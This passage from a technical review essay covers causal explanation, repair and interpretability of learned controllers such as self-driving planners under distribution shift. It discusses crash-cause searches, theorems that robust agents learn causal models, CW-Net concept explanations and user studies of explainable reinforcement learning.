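ISAR improves the network's parameters by trial and error without looking for causes, so an engineer would learn that the new network is better but not what was wrong with the old one. Work on safe repair has continued in this direction. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), for example, uses a verifier to find corrections to a controller's actions and combines them into a small patch.

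The follow-up also assumes that the environment stays the same, so after a shift, success in the protected regions is no longer certain. If a verifier proved that the braking car stops in time on damp roads with good tyres, the proof does not apply to worn tyres. The engineers would need to rerun the verifier for worn tyres before repairing the controller, or they might protect behaviour that has become dangerous.

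### Which obstacles caused a crash?

Elimelech and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, look for causes in the surroundings instead of the controller. They studied a simulated car that uses a neural network and a laser scanner to steer along a track with obstacles. Given a crash, they look for a sufficient explanation, which is a set of obstacles that meets two conditions:

- EX1: With every other obstacle removed, these obstacles still produce the same outcome.
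- EX2: No smaller part of the set does so.

An actual cause of a crash is something that, if changed, would have prevented it, while a sufficient explanation is a set of conditions that is enough to reproduce it. If three obstacles together make a car crash, the sufficient explanation includes all three, but removing any one of them may prevent the crash. A crash can have several sufficient explanations, so a repair that eliminates one may leave another in place.

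One necessary precaution is to exclude obstacles that the car had not yet observed when it crashed. An obstacle at the end of the track cannot have contributed to a crash near the start. But if the search removes the early obstacles, the car may drive on and hit the later one, which would then look like an explanation for the original crash.

The second precaution is to distinguish between types of crash. In one example, Elimelech and colleagues removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but in a different way. The remaining obstacles therefore explain a crash, but not the original one. Elimelech and colleagues count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. They don't require exactly the same path, because removing almost anything changes the path slightly.

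This also solves the problem of the two crates. Their causal model has no variables for the steps between the obstacles and the outcome, so it cannot hold "hits second" at its actual value as AC2(b) requires. If the outcome were "collision", the second crate alone would be enough to produce it, but only the first crate can explain the outcome "hits the first crate".

The most direct way to find an explanation is to rerun the crash with every subset of the observed obstacles, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of runs. A guided search instead starts by removing obstacles at random in a fixed number of sample runs to estimate each one's responsibility for the crash. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the same crash happens. Finally, it tries every subset of these added obstacles to find the smallest that reproduces the crash.

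Elimelech and colleagues compared the methods on 32 simulated crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The median number of runs, including the samples, was as follows:

| Obstacles | Every subset | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 | 3 |
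| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 | 3 |

With 15 obstacles, the guided search with 200 samples needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search and found explanations of the same size. With six or nine obstacles, the 200 samples alone took more runs than trying every subset. With only 100 samples, the guided search needed slightly fewer runs than the exhaustive search for nine obstacles but more for 15, probably because its estimates of responsibility were too rough. The search then had to add more obstacles before the crash happened again, which left more subsets to try.

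Skipping the final step saves many runs but gives worse explanations. With 15 obstacles and 200 samples, the search took 207 runs without that step, but the median explanation contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

The result for 15 obstacles is less certain than it looks. The number of runs in an exhaustive search is always a power of two, and with eight crashes the median is the average of the middle two. The only two powers of two that average 1,152 are 256 and 2,048, so one of the middle crashes needed fewer runs than the guided search's median of 399, and the other needed about five times that median. The car had observed eight obstacles in the first case and eleven in the second, so the number of observed obstacles predicts the number of runs better than the total number on the track does.

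### When causes are a matter of degree

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and often a small shift in its position would have prevented the crash. Yaacov and colleagues therefore let obstacles move. They redefine responsibility as

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the original crash. An obstacle that only had to move slightly has a responsibility close to 1.

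In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new definition, their estimated responsibilities were 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90. The three obstacles that formed the sufficient explanation had the highest values, so a search from highest to lowest responsibility would find them first.

Yaacov and colleagues tested this ranking on 15 tracks in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes per track and 10 to 14 obstacles per crash. The new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one. For each possible explanation of a crash, they also measured how early in each ranking all of its obstacles had appeared. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the other.

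The new measure requires a way to compare different kinds of change. This is straightforward when every change moves an obstacle. But for the braking car, we must decide how many millimetres of tread count as much as a given change in wetness, and a different decision could make the weather more responsible than the tyres. Anyone who reports these values should therefore state how they measured distance.

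In both studies, the shape of the track and the car's dynamics are fixed background conditions. The methods can find which obstacles led to a crash, but they would need additional variables to trace a crash to the tyres.

### Finding causes in recorded runs

An engineer who has many recorded runs may be able to compare them without simulating new ones. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, translate the first two Halpern–Pearl conditions into a search through such records. A controller's decision counts as a cause of a failure if:

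- in at least one run, the failure follows the decision;
- in another run, neither the decision nor the failure happens;
- in every run that matches the first on the relevant variables, the decision leads to the failure.

They omit the minimality condition AC3 to simplify the search, so the cause they find may include unnecessary parts.

Checking every combination of runs would take too long. The first two conditions each need only one example, so the algorithm looks for examples in a small sample of runs and enlarges the sample if it finds none. The last condition must hold for all matching runs, so the algorithm merges similar states to check it faster. If the merging produces a false counterexample, the algorithm removes it and checks again. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that any cause their algorithm finds in the merged data is also a cause in the full data, but the algorithm may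 miss some causes.

They tested it on simulated runs of another version of the mountain car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. It processed 80,000 lander runs in less than 250 seconds. A general-purpose logic solver without the merging ran into a 20-minute time limit at 20,000 runs, and an ordinary data search did so at 55,000.

In one example, two landers had drifted to the same position left of the landing pad. One fired its left engine, which pushed it to the right, and landed on the pad. The other fired its main engine and missed. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the miss. This explanation is much more useful than a list of 153 cells because it identifies one decision and a better alternative.

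However, the comparison is reliable only if the runs are closely matched. The lander's state has eight variables, including its angle and rate of rotation, but the analysis used only its position, velocity and choice of engine. If the second lander was tilted and the first upright, firing the left engine might not have saved it.

A distribution shift makes good matches harder to find. When the car's tyres have just worn out, its records contain few stops on worn tyres and perhaps no successful ones from 20 metres per second on a damp road. If the records do not include tread depth, the algorithm might match Tuesday's overshoot with a successful stop from before the tyres wore out, and attribute the overshoot to a small difference in how the controller braked rather than to the worn tyres.

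According to Elimelech and colleagues, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) instead learn a Bayesian causal model from simulation data and use it to generate explanations of robot failures. For the car, such a model might contain the probability of an overshoot for each combination of speed, wetness and tread. It could explain a new overshoot without more simulations, and it could represent uncertainty. But its probabilities describe what usually happens, so if most overshoots on damp roads involve worn tyres, the model may identify the tyres as the cause even when the car slid on a patch of oil. Rerunning the particular stop would better distinguish these cases, provided the simulator can represent oil.

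### Replaying a failure after the world has changed

Causal repair and the two crash studies depend on rerunning the failure in a simulator. Lu and colleagues assume that their simulator is exact and deterministic. In the crash studies, the original crashes happened in the same simulators used to analyse them, so the replays were bound to match. A simulated replay of a real car's failure may not match the original, and a distribution shift makes a mismatch more likely because engineers usually build the simulator before the shift.

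Suppose the simulator still models good tyres. When an engineer replays Tuesday's stop on a damp road, the simulated car stops in 31 metres and the failure does not recur. This result is useful because it suggests that the simulator is missing something.

It is worse if the simulator reproduces the failure for the wrong reason. If the engineer assumes that the road was wet, the simulated car with good tyres needs 41 metres to stop, as the real one did. The engineer would then blame the rain and conclude that the car would have stopped in time on a damp road, although the real road was damp. The repair might be to start braking 45 metres before an obstacle, which is enough in the simulator even on a wet road. The real car, with its worn tyres, would overshoot by 6 metres the next time it rained.

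The engineer should find out what changed before looking for the cause of a particular failure. If several answers remain possible, the engineer can repeat the analysis for each and rely only on conclusions that hold in all of them. Some counterfactuals remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

These methods are also slow. For the mountain car, moving one successful table back towards the original took 1,231 simulator runs and about two and a half hours. A faster version took 880 runs and 83 minutes. ISAR's verifier took an average of 233 seconds per region of the underwater vehicle's starting states, so checking all 2,000 regions once would take about 130 hours of processor time.

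The crash studies count runs because simulation takes up most of the computing time. Even if each run took a tenth of a second, the median of 399 runs would take 40 seconds, while the braking car stops in about four. Many processors could share the work, but several steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

A car that overshoots a stop in traffic has to slow down before it can find out exactly why. It can save the sensor data, the controller's version and its estimate of grip so that engineers can replay the stop overnight. If the replay shows that the car would have stopped safely at its old speed, they can restore that speed before the next trip.

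## Does a controller that adapts well already contain a causal model?

A controller that treats fast windscreen wipers as a sign of low grip will slow down needlessly when someone cleans a dusty windscreen on a dry road. To choose well both then and in the rain, the controller must behave in a way that reflects that rain causes both the wiping and the low grip.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. If this holds for real controllers, their networks might already contain the information needed for a causal explanation.

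### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns a single decision. An agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, which depends on the decision and on the environment. Regret is the expected utility that the agent loses by not choosing optimally:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

A local shift replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where the rule f does not depend on any other variable. For example, a local shift could make every road wet or add two degrees to every temperature. A mixture applies one local shift with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

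Richens and Everitt prove that knowing an optimal policy for every mixture of local shifts is almost always enough to determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For instance, if a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes and not their average, the best decision stays the same, so we cannot detect the variable from it.

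If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. For example, a car might choose between driving fast and driving slowly on a road whose wetness and grip it cannot observe. It scores 1 for driving fast when grip is good or slowly when grip is poor, and 0 otherwise. We know the scoring rule, but not the probability p that a wet road has poor grip.

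We make the road wet and tell the controller, which chooses to drive slowly. We then mix in a second shift: with probability 1 − q, someone also treats the road so that its grip is good. The probability of poor grip is now p × q, so driving slowly is better only if p × q is greater than 0.5. We tell the controller different values of q and find that it switches from fast to slow at 0.625. Both speeds must be equally good at that point, so

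p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

On a dry road, the controller chooses to drive fast, so the second shift has to make the grip poor. If the controller switches at q = 0.556, the probability of good grip on a dry road is 0.5 / 0.556 = 0.9, and the probability of poor grip is 0.1. Wetness therefore affects grip, because the probability of poor grip is 0.8 on a wet road and 0.1 on a dry one.

Finally, we leave the wetness alone and mix in poor grip again. If the controller switches at q = 0.725, roads have good grip 69% of the time and poor grip 31%. The road must be wet 30% of the time, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. This gives us the whole two-variable model without testing a road.

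Regret makes these measurements less precise. If the controller may lose up to 0.1 points, it could switch on the wet road anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, and we would know only that p is between 0.73 and 0.89. If p were 0.8 on wet roads and 0.75 on dry ones, we might not detect the difference. Halving the regret roughly halves the range. The procedure also worked in simulation on 1,000 random environments, but each had only two hidden yes-or-no variables.

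### Do real controllers meet the conditions?

Richens and Everitt's result requires the controller to adapt to a wide family of shifts. If we tested it only on fully wet and fully dry roads, the rule "slow if wet, fast if dry" would have no regret, but we could infer only that poor grip is more likely than not on wet roads and unlikely on dry ones. We could calculate the exact probabilities above only because the controller chose correctly at every value of q. The robots in earlier experiments faced a handful of changes in mass, friction or gravity, so their success does not show that they meet this condition. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply a less complete causal model, but they do not prove how much that model would contain.

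Low regret is also a stricter standard than safety. A fallback controller that always stops the car may be safe under most shifts without any causal knowledge. But it has high regret whenever the car could have continued, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of each shift, but a car receives no such description when its tyres wear. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the description is in effect a sensor outside the causal graph of the world. Richens and Everitt had already argued that adapting to a known shift is easier, so an agent that adapts to unknown shifts needs at least the same knowledge.

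That argument is valid, but far fewer controllers will have low regret if they have to detect the shift themselves. In the example, a car that was not given q would have to choose the same speed for every q, which would often be wrong. Even Rapid Motor Adaptation, which infers conditions from recent motion, needs some movement under the new conditions before it can adapt.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study how an agent could plan when it doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent starts with a causal model and a set of possible shifts, and assigns a probability to each combination of state and shift. After every action, it updates these probabilities from what it observes. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a plan keeps a mathematical form that standard planning algorithms can handle. The designer supplies the causal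 model, so the paper does not show that the agent had to learn one.

The same paper shows why adapting to a shift may not require identifying it. Suppose someone tampers with a fair coin so that it lands heads three times in four. The tampering might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into a head and half of all heads into tails. An agent can bet correctly on the coin without knowing which happened, but an explanation of the change would have to distinguish them.

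**Decisions that do not affect the environment.** The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision cannot alter any part of the environment that influences the utility. Image classification meets this condition because choosing a label does not change the image. Most control tasks do not, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge. When a car brakes, it changes its own speed, which determines whether it stops in time. The two-speed example met the condition only because it treated speed as a single choice that could not affect the road. Richens and Everitt still expected the theorem to extend to control because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs.

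### Results for agents that change their world

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved such an extension for agents whose actions affect their environment. A shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm that recovers the causal model from optimal policies, except for the mechanisms of variables that the decision affects directly. The braking car's deceleration is one of these variables, because it depends on the brake command as well as on grip. The algorithm might therefore recover how rain affects grip but not how the brakes slow the car, which is the mechanism a worn brake pad would change.

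Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. Each goal can require up to n steps in sequence, and the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times that of an optimal agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices between goals yield an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

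|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.30 for goals of five steps, but only 0.09 for goals of 50. The estimate again comes from the point where a choice switches. For instance, the car could choose between aiming for at most k successful stops in 50 attempts and aiming for more than k. If its preference switches when k is about 40, the probability of a successful stop is about 0.8.

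Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to learn these probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals. The mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agent had mastered.

This result is less useful for explaining adaptation because it assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. Those probabilities also don't determine which variables cause which within a single time step. If wheel slip and weak deceleration always appear in the same time step, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

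*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the conditions further by allowing random choices and requiring low regret only on average. If the agent can observe the whole state, its choices still reveal approximately what each action does. If it cannot, low regret requires a memory that distinguishes histories with different consequences for the tested tasks, but does not reveal the hidden mechanisms. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the argument to such settings.

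Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the car stops in time on 80% of damp roads from 18 metres per second and on 50% from 20. On Wednesday, it stopped safely from 18. From these two percentages alone, the probability that it would have overshot from 20 could be anywhere between 38% and 63%. It is 38% if the car can always stop from 18 whenever it can stop from 20, but that knowledge comes from physics. Justifying a claim that the old behaviour would have failed on a particular occasion therefore requires more than can be extracted using these theorems.

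### A policy can encode a model without using it

The Alignment Forum post also criticises the term "world model". Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that someone can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent in the right way, but not that the agent uses such a model to make decisions. The post compares this with a classic theorem about rational choice. If a person's bets are consistent enough, we can calculate a utility for each outcome, even if the person has never thought in those terms.

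Two versions of the two-speed controller show the difference. One stores the probability 0.8, multiplies it by q and compares the result with 0.5. The other stores a table with the entry "wet road: drive slowly if q is above 0.625". They always make the same choice, so the extraction procedure recovers the same causal model from both. But the explanation "the car slowed down because it calculated a high probability of poor grip" is true only of the first, because the second looked up a threshold instead of calculating that probability.

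The objection is sound, and Richens and colleagues state that their later result proves only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. The extracted model can still help to justify an adaptation, because an accurate model of the road predicts stopping distances regardless of how it was obtained. But to explain why the controller changed its behaviour, an engineer needs evidence about its internal workings, which faithfulness tests can provide.

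### What extraction would take

To apply Richens and Everitt's procedure, an engineer needs a list of the relevant variables, including any common causes, and the exact utility function. The extracted model is readable because the engineer has already named its variables. If the list omits tread depth, the procedure cannot recover it.

The engineer must also observe the controller's choices under a very large number of shifts. With ten yes-or-no variables, the engineer has up to 5,120 probabilities to recover, one for each variable and each combination of the other nine. The published algorithm finds each switching point by trying random values of q. At 1,000 trials per switching point, it would need about five million trials in total. A search that repeatedly halves the range would need only about ten per switching point, but it works only if the controller switches cleanly.

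If a controller infers the shift from its sensors, each query also requires running the controller under the new conditions until it adapts. To do this in a simulator, the engineer needs a model of how each shift affects the sensors and the vehicle, and so must already have much of the causal model that the procedure is supposed to reveal.

Extraction could still show where the controller is mistaken. If the controller switched at q = 0.833 on the wet road, its choices would imply that wet roads have poor grip only 60% of the time. The true figure is 80%, so the engineer would learn that the controller underestimates the effect of rain. This reading assumes that the controller's choices are consistent with some model, even an inaccurate one, which may not be true of a controller that behaves erratically after a shift.

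Researchers can also look inside the network. They train a small model, called a probe, to read a quantity such as friction from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the output changes as it would if the friction itself had changed. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

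Unlike extraction from choices, this can provide evidence that the network uses the information. It can also find knowledge that a controller fails to act on. But as Richens and colleagues point out, a probe usually recovers the current state, not the rules by which it changes. A probe may also need retraining after a distribution shift or an update to the network, so a controller that fine-tunes itself on the road could make its probes unreliable.

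## How are such explanations tested, for truth and for use to people?

An explanation that names a cause implies that the behaviour would have been different if that cause alone had been different. Engineers can test this by changing the cause and rerunning the decision. Suppose the braking car reports that it lowered its top speed to 18 metres per second because its grip estimate fell to 0.5. An engineer can load that evening's sensor data and the controller version in use at the time, replace the estimate with 0.65, and rerun the decision with the other inputs unchanged. If the car keeps its old limit of 20 metres per second, the explanation passes the test. If it still lowers the limit, something else was probably responsible.

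The test is stricter if the explanation also predicts where the behaviour should change. The car needs a grip of at least 0.58 to stop within 35 metres from 20 metres per second. If the software lowers the limit because the car could not otherwise stop in time, a grip estimate of 0.60 should leave the limit at 20 and an estimate of 0.56 should lower it. A controller that slows down on every damp road would fail this test, although it also lowers the limit when grip is 0.5. The engineer should also change inputs that are irrelevant according to the explanation, such as the brightness of the camera image, and check that the limit stays the same.

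If an explanation passes the test, we know why the controller slowed the car down, but not whether the tyres were worn. When the car's deceleration sensor reads too low, correcting the grip estimate would restore the old speed limit, but fitting new tyres would make no difference.

### Where the test can mislead

Changing one input may create a combination that never occurs on the road, as in a search for counterfactuals. A neural network may then react to the mismatch between a high grip estimate and heavy wheel slip rather than to the grip estimate itself.

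A second cause can also hide the first, as with the two crates on the road. If the car was passing roadworks with a limit of 18 metres per second, the engineer would also have to remove that limit to see the effect of the grip estimate.

Controllers that learn on the road need a much longer replay. If a network has updated itself for a month, changing today's grip estimate shows how the current network responds, but not why it changed. To test whether worn tyres caused the updates, the engineer has to rerun the month in simulation with good tyres, starting from the month-old copy of the network. Some of the updates may happen anyway, because the network may still be improving at its original task.

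### CW-Net: concepts on the way to a trajectory

One way to make an explanation faithful is to build it into the controller. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which they published in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner, the neural network that chooses the car's trajectory. A decision then takes four steps:

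1. The first part of the planner condenses the sensor data into an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net translates the summary into concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses these concepts to choose a trajectory.
4. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car.

The training data contained 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Kenny and colleagues also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding it would not make the car drive worse. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who helped to lead the research, reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading algorithms. Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the last stage acts only on the concepts.

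The team tested CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, using an experimental planner with known gaps. On one occasion, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. They learned from the display that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

Removing the cone was an intervention that tested the driver's explanation, and the explanation failed. This result alone does not show that the phantom vehicle caused the stop, because the car might have stopped for something else at that location. CW-Net's design lets an engineer test this directly by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, rerunning the last stage and checking whether the new trajectory still includes a stop.

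In another test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the displayed concepts indicated that it had not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and an emergency braking system stopped the car when it got too close. The driver became more careful near the cyclist. According to Tomov, later analysis confirmed that the emergency system had done the braking.

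The team also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of the car's behaviour, but does not give the size of the improvement.

### What CW-Net's guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the step from the concepts to the trajectory, so the concepts may still describe the road incorrectly. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was a faithful explanation of the stop near the cone, since the planner did act on that concept, but there was no vehicle. An engineer can use such an explanation to find the fault, but a passenger who can't see the road ahead may believe the car has stopped for a good reason.

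The guarantee also covers only the car's planner. In the cyclist case, CW-Net explained the planned trajectory, but the emergency brakes stopped the car. The driver had to work out from the missing concept that something was wrong. A complete explanation would also have recorded that the emergency system took over and what triggered it.

The guarantee also does not extend to the original planner. CW-Net imitates that planner, so its explanations apply to the version with CW-Net inserted. A small difference in average performance does not show that the two versions have the same reasons for their choices, or even that they choose the same trajectory in every scene, since planners with equal average scores can fail in different scenes.

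A subtler problem arises if the last stage receives the concepts as numbers instead of as yes or no. Suppose "close to cyclist" has a score of 0.81 in wide lanes and 0.83 in narrow ones. The last stage could use this difference to respond to lane width, and a driver who saw only the concept's name would not know. This is a form of leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name does not suggest.

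### Concepts after a shift

A concept detector learns from examples, so a distribution shift can make it unreliable too. In thick fog, the score for "close to cyclist" might stay low even when the car is beside a cyclist. CW-Net would still explain the planner's decision faithfully, but the decision would be dangerous.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) finds that networks that make predictions through human-readable concepts predict those concepts with significantly more uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data. High uncertainty could therefore serve as a warning that a car's explanations may be wrong. This would not catch every error, because a detector can also report a vehicle that isn't there with high confidence.

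The same paper studies what happens when someone corrects the concepts by hand. If all information passes through the concepts, enough corrections make the network about as accurate on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, because each correction replaces an unreliable score with a standard value. The benefit is harder to obtain in networks where some information bypasses the concepts, since that information may also be unreliable after a shift. This supports CW-Net's strict design, in which the last stage receives only the concepts.

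That design has a drawback when the shift involves something without a concept. If no concept represents grip, the last stage of the planner has no direct way to respond to worn tyres or include them in an explanation. The planner might brake earlier because the car keeps getting "close to stopped vehicle", and an engineer would see this concept on the display every time without learning that the tyres were worn.

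### Action influence models

Other methods leave the controller unchanged and fit a separate causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this with an action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. The labels are needed because the effect of one variable on another may depend on what the agent does. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers only if the agent trains soldiers.

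A developer first draws the arrows of the causal graph by hand. While the agent learns to play, a regression model estimates the equation for each combination of variable and action. To answer "why did you do A?", the software follows the arrows from action A to the reward and reports only the beginning and end of the chain, because a long chain could overwhelm the reader.

To answer "why not B?", the software works out the conditions under which B would have been the better choice and reports how they differ from the actual ones. In one example, the explanation for why the agent builds supply depots instead of barracks is that it needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. For the braking car, the answer to "why not stay at 20 metres per second?" could be that grip is 0.5 and would have to be at least 0.58.

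Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the models could predict the agents' next actions. Accuracy with linear regression was 94.7% for a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions, 83.8% for CartPole and only 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method could not handle well. High accuracy makes an explanation more credible, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention. The equations describe how actions affect the game and may predict the agent's choice without representing how its network made that choice.

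### The study with 120 participants

The human study tested whether such explanations help people understand the StarCraft agent. Madumal and colleagues recruited participants online and divided them evenly among four conditions: causal explanations, more detailed causal explanations, explanations that only named a relevant variable, and no explanations. Participants watched five 15-second clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They all then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Half of the prediction tasks used a causal chain that participants had already seen, but with different values, and the other half required them to combine chains.

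A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong prediction none, for a maximum of 16:

| Explanation | Mean score | Difference from no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.43 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | – | – |

Participants also did significantly better with causal explanations than with explanations that named a relevant variable (p = 0.034). When "I don't know" earned nothing, mean scores were equivalent to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with no explanation. This is a useful improvement, but people given causal explanations still got almost a third of the predictions wrong. The extra detail did not help, and participants did slightly worse on tasks that required combining chains.

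Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and better in level of detail than those that named a relevant variable, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale. Their predictions differed significantly, but their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not.

Trust did not increase significantly on any of the four measures (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent played badly, unchanged trust could be a good result. We cannot know whether it was, because the study did not measure whether people trusted the agent more when it deserved their trust.

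### A surrogate for strategy

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removes the need to draw the arrows by hand. Experts still choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. The software estimates how a change in each variable would affect every other, using a model that adds up many small decision trees. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. The estimates are causal only if the chosen variables include every common cause.

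To measure faithfulness, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller used the variables with arrows into an action to predict the agent's choice of action. The accuracies were as follows:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

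These predictions do not show that the graphs would pass the intervention test for faithfulness. A model can predict well from something that is not a cause, as the classifier that relied on windscreen wipers did. The paper describes the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour in the recorded games, not as its internal reasoning. After a runtime adaptation, those recordings would show how the old controller behaved.

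Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried the tool. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the causal model, and four out of eight when they had SHAP values and could look back at earlier states but had no causal model. If we treat the 16 answers as independent, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller present the study as exploratory. One player misread two negative arrows between a pair of unit types as a contradiction until the experimenter helped them understand that the arrows represented a trade-off.

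### Explaining driving decisions with simulated alternatives

CEMA explains a self-driving car's decisions without a fixed causal graph. For each question about an action, it simulates 100 counterfactual versions of the scene and uses them to rank the possible causes. Suppose a car changed lanes behind a slow lorry. If the car usually stays in its lane in the versions where the lorry drives faster, the lorry's speed is likely to rank highly.

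*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) tests CEMA in four driving scenarios and five simulated conversations. The paper reports that the causes CEMA identified, and their ranking, agreed with experts' explanations. CEMA also identified the relevant causes when many other vehicles were present, and the results were robust to changes in the number of simulations and in the accuracy of the model that generates them.

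Agreement with experts is a weaker test than intervention, because an expert can be wrong about a learned controller. The safety driver near the traffic cone was experienced, but an explanation that matched the driver's would have been wrong. CEMA's tolerance of an inaccurate model is more relevant to adaptation, since a shift makes models inaccurate. But a consistent error in a model may do more harm than random errors. If every simulated road has good grip, all 100 alternatives will omit the effect of the worn tyres.

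### Explaining self-adaptive systems

XRL-DINE is designed for online reinforcement learning, in which a self-adaptive system keeps learning while it operates. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) studied it with users in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. Explaining such a system is harder than explaining a controller that has stopped learning, because someone may want to know why it took an action and why it would have acted differently last week.

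*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) introduces EARL, a software library that generates counterfactual explanations. Given a decision, EARL looks for another state in which the controller would have chosen differently. The test system was a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations. A trained controller chose how many bikes to move and between which stations, based on 38 features such as bike counts, weather and the type of day.

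EARL includes four methods. GANterfactual-RL generates new states with a neural network, while the three versions of RACCER search for states that the system can reach from real ones. One version, RACCER-Rewind, changes past actions and can therefore answer questions about what would have had to happen earlier. Gajcin and colleagues tested all four on 100 decisions for which the choice of action mattered most:

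| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL was fast only after about 16 hours of training. Some of its states were impossible because it does not consider how one feature affects another. For example, a station might hold more bikes than it has room for. Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, so an operator would know that the controller would have acted differently in another situation, but not which differences would have caused the change in action. To find out, an engineer could change the features one at a time and in small groups, as in the search for the obstacles that caused a crash.

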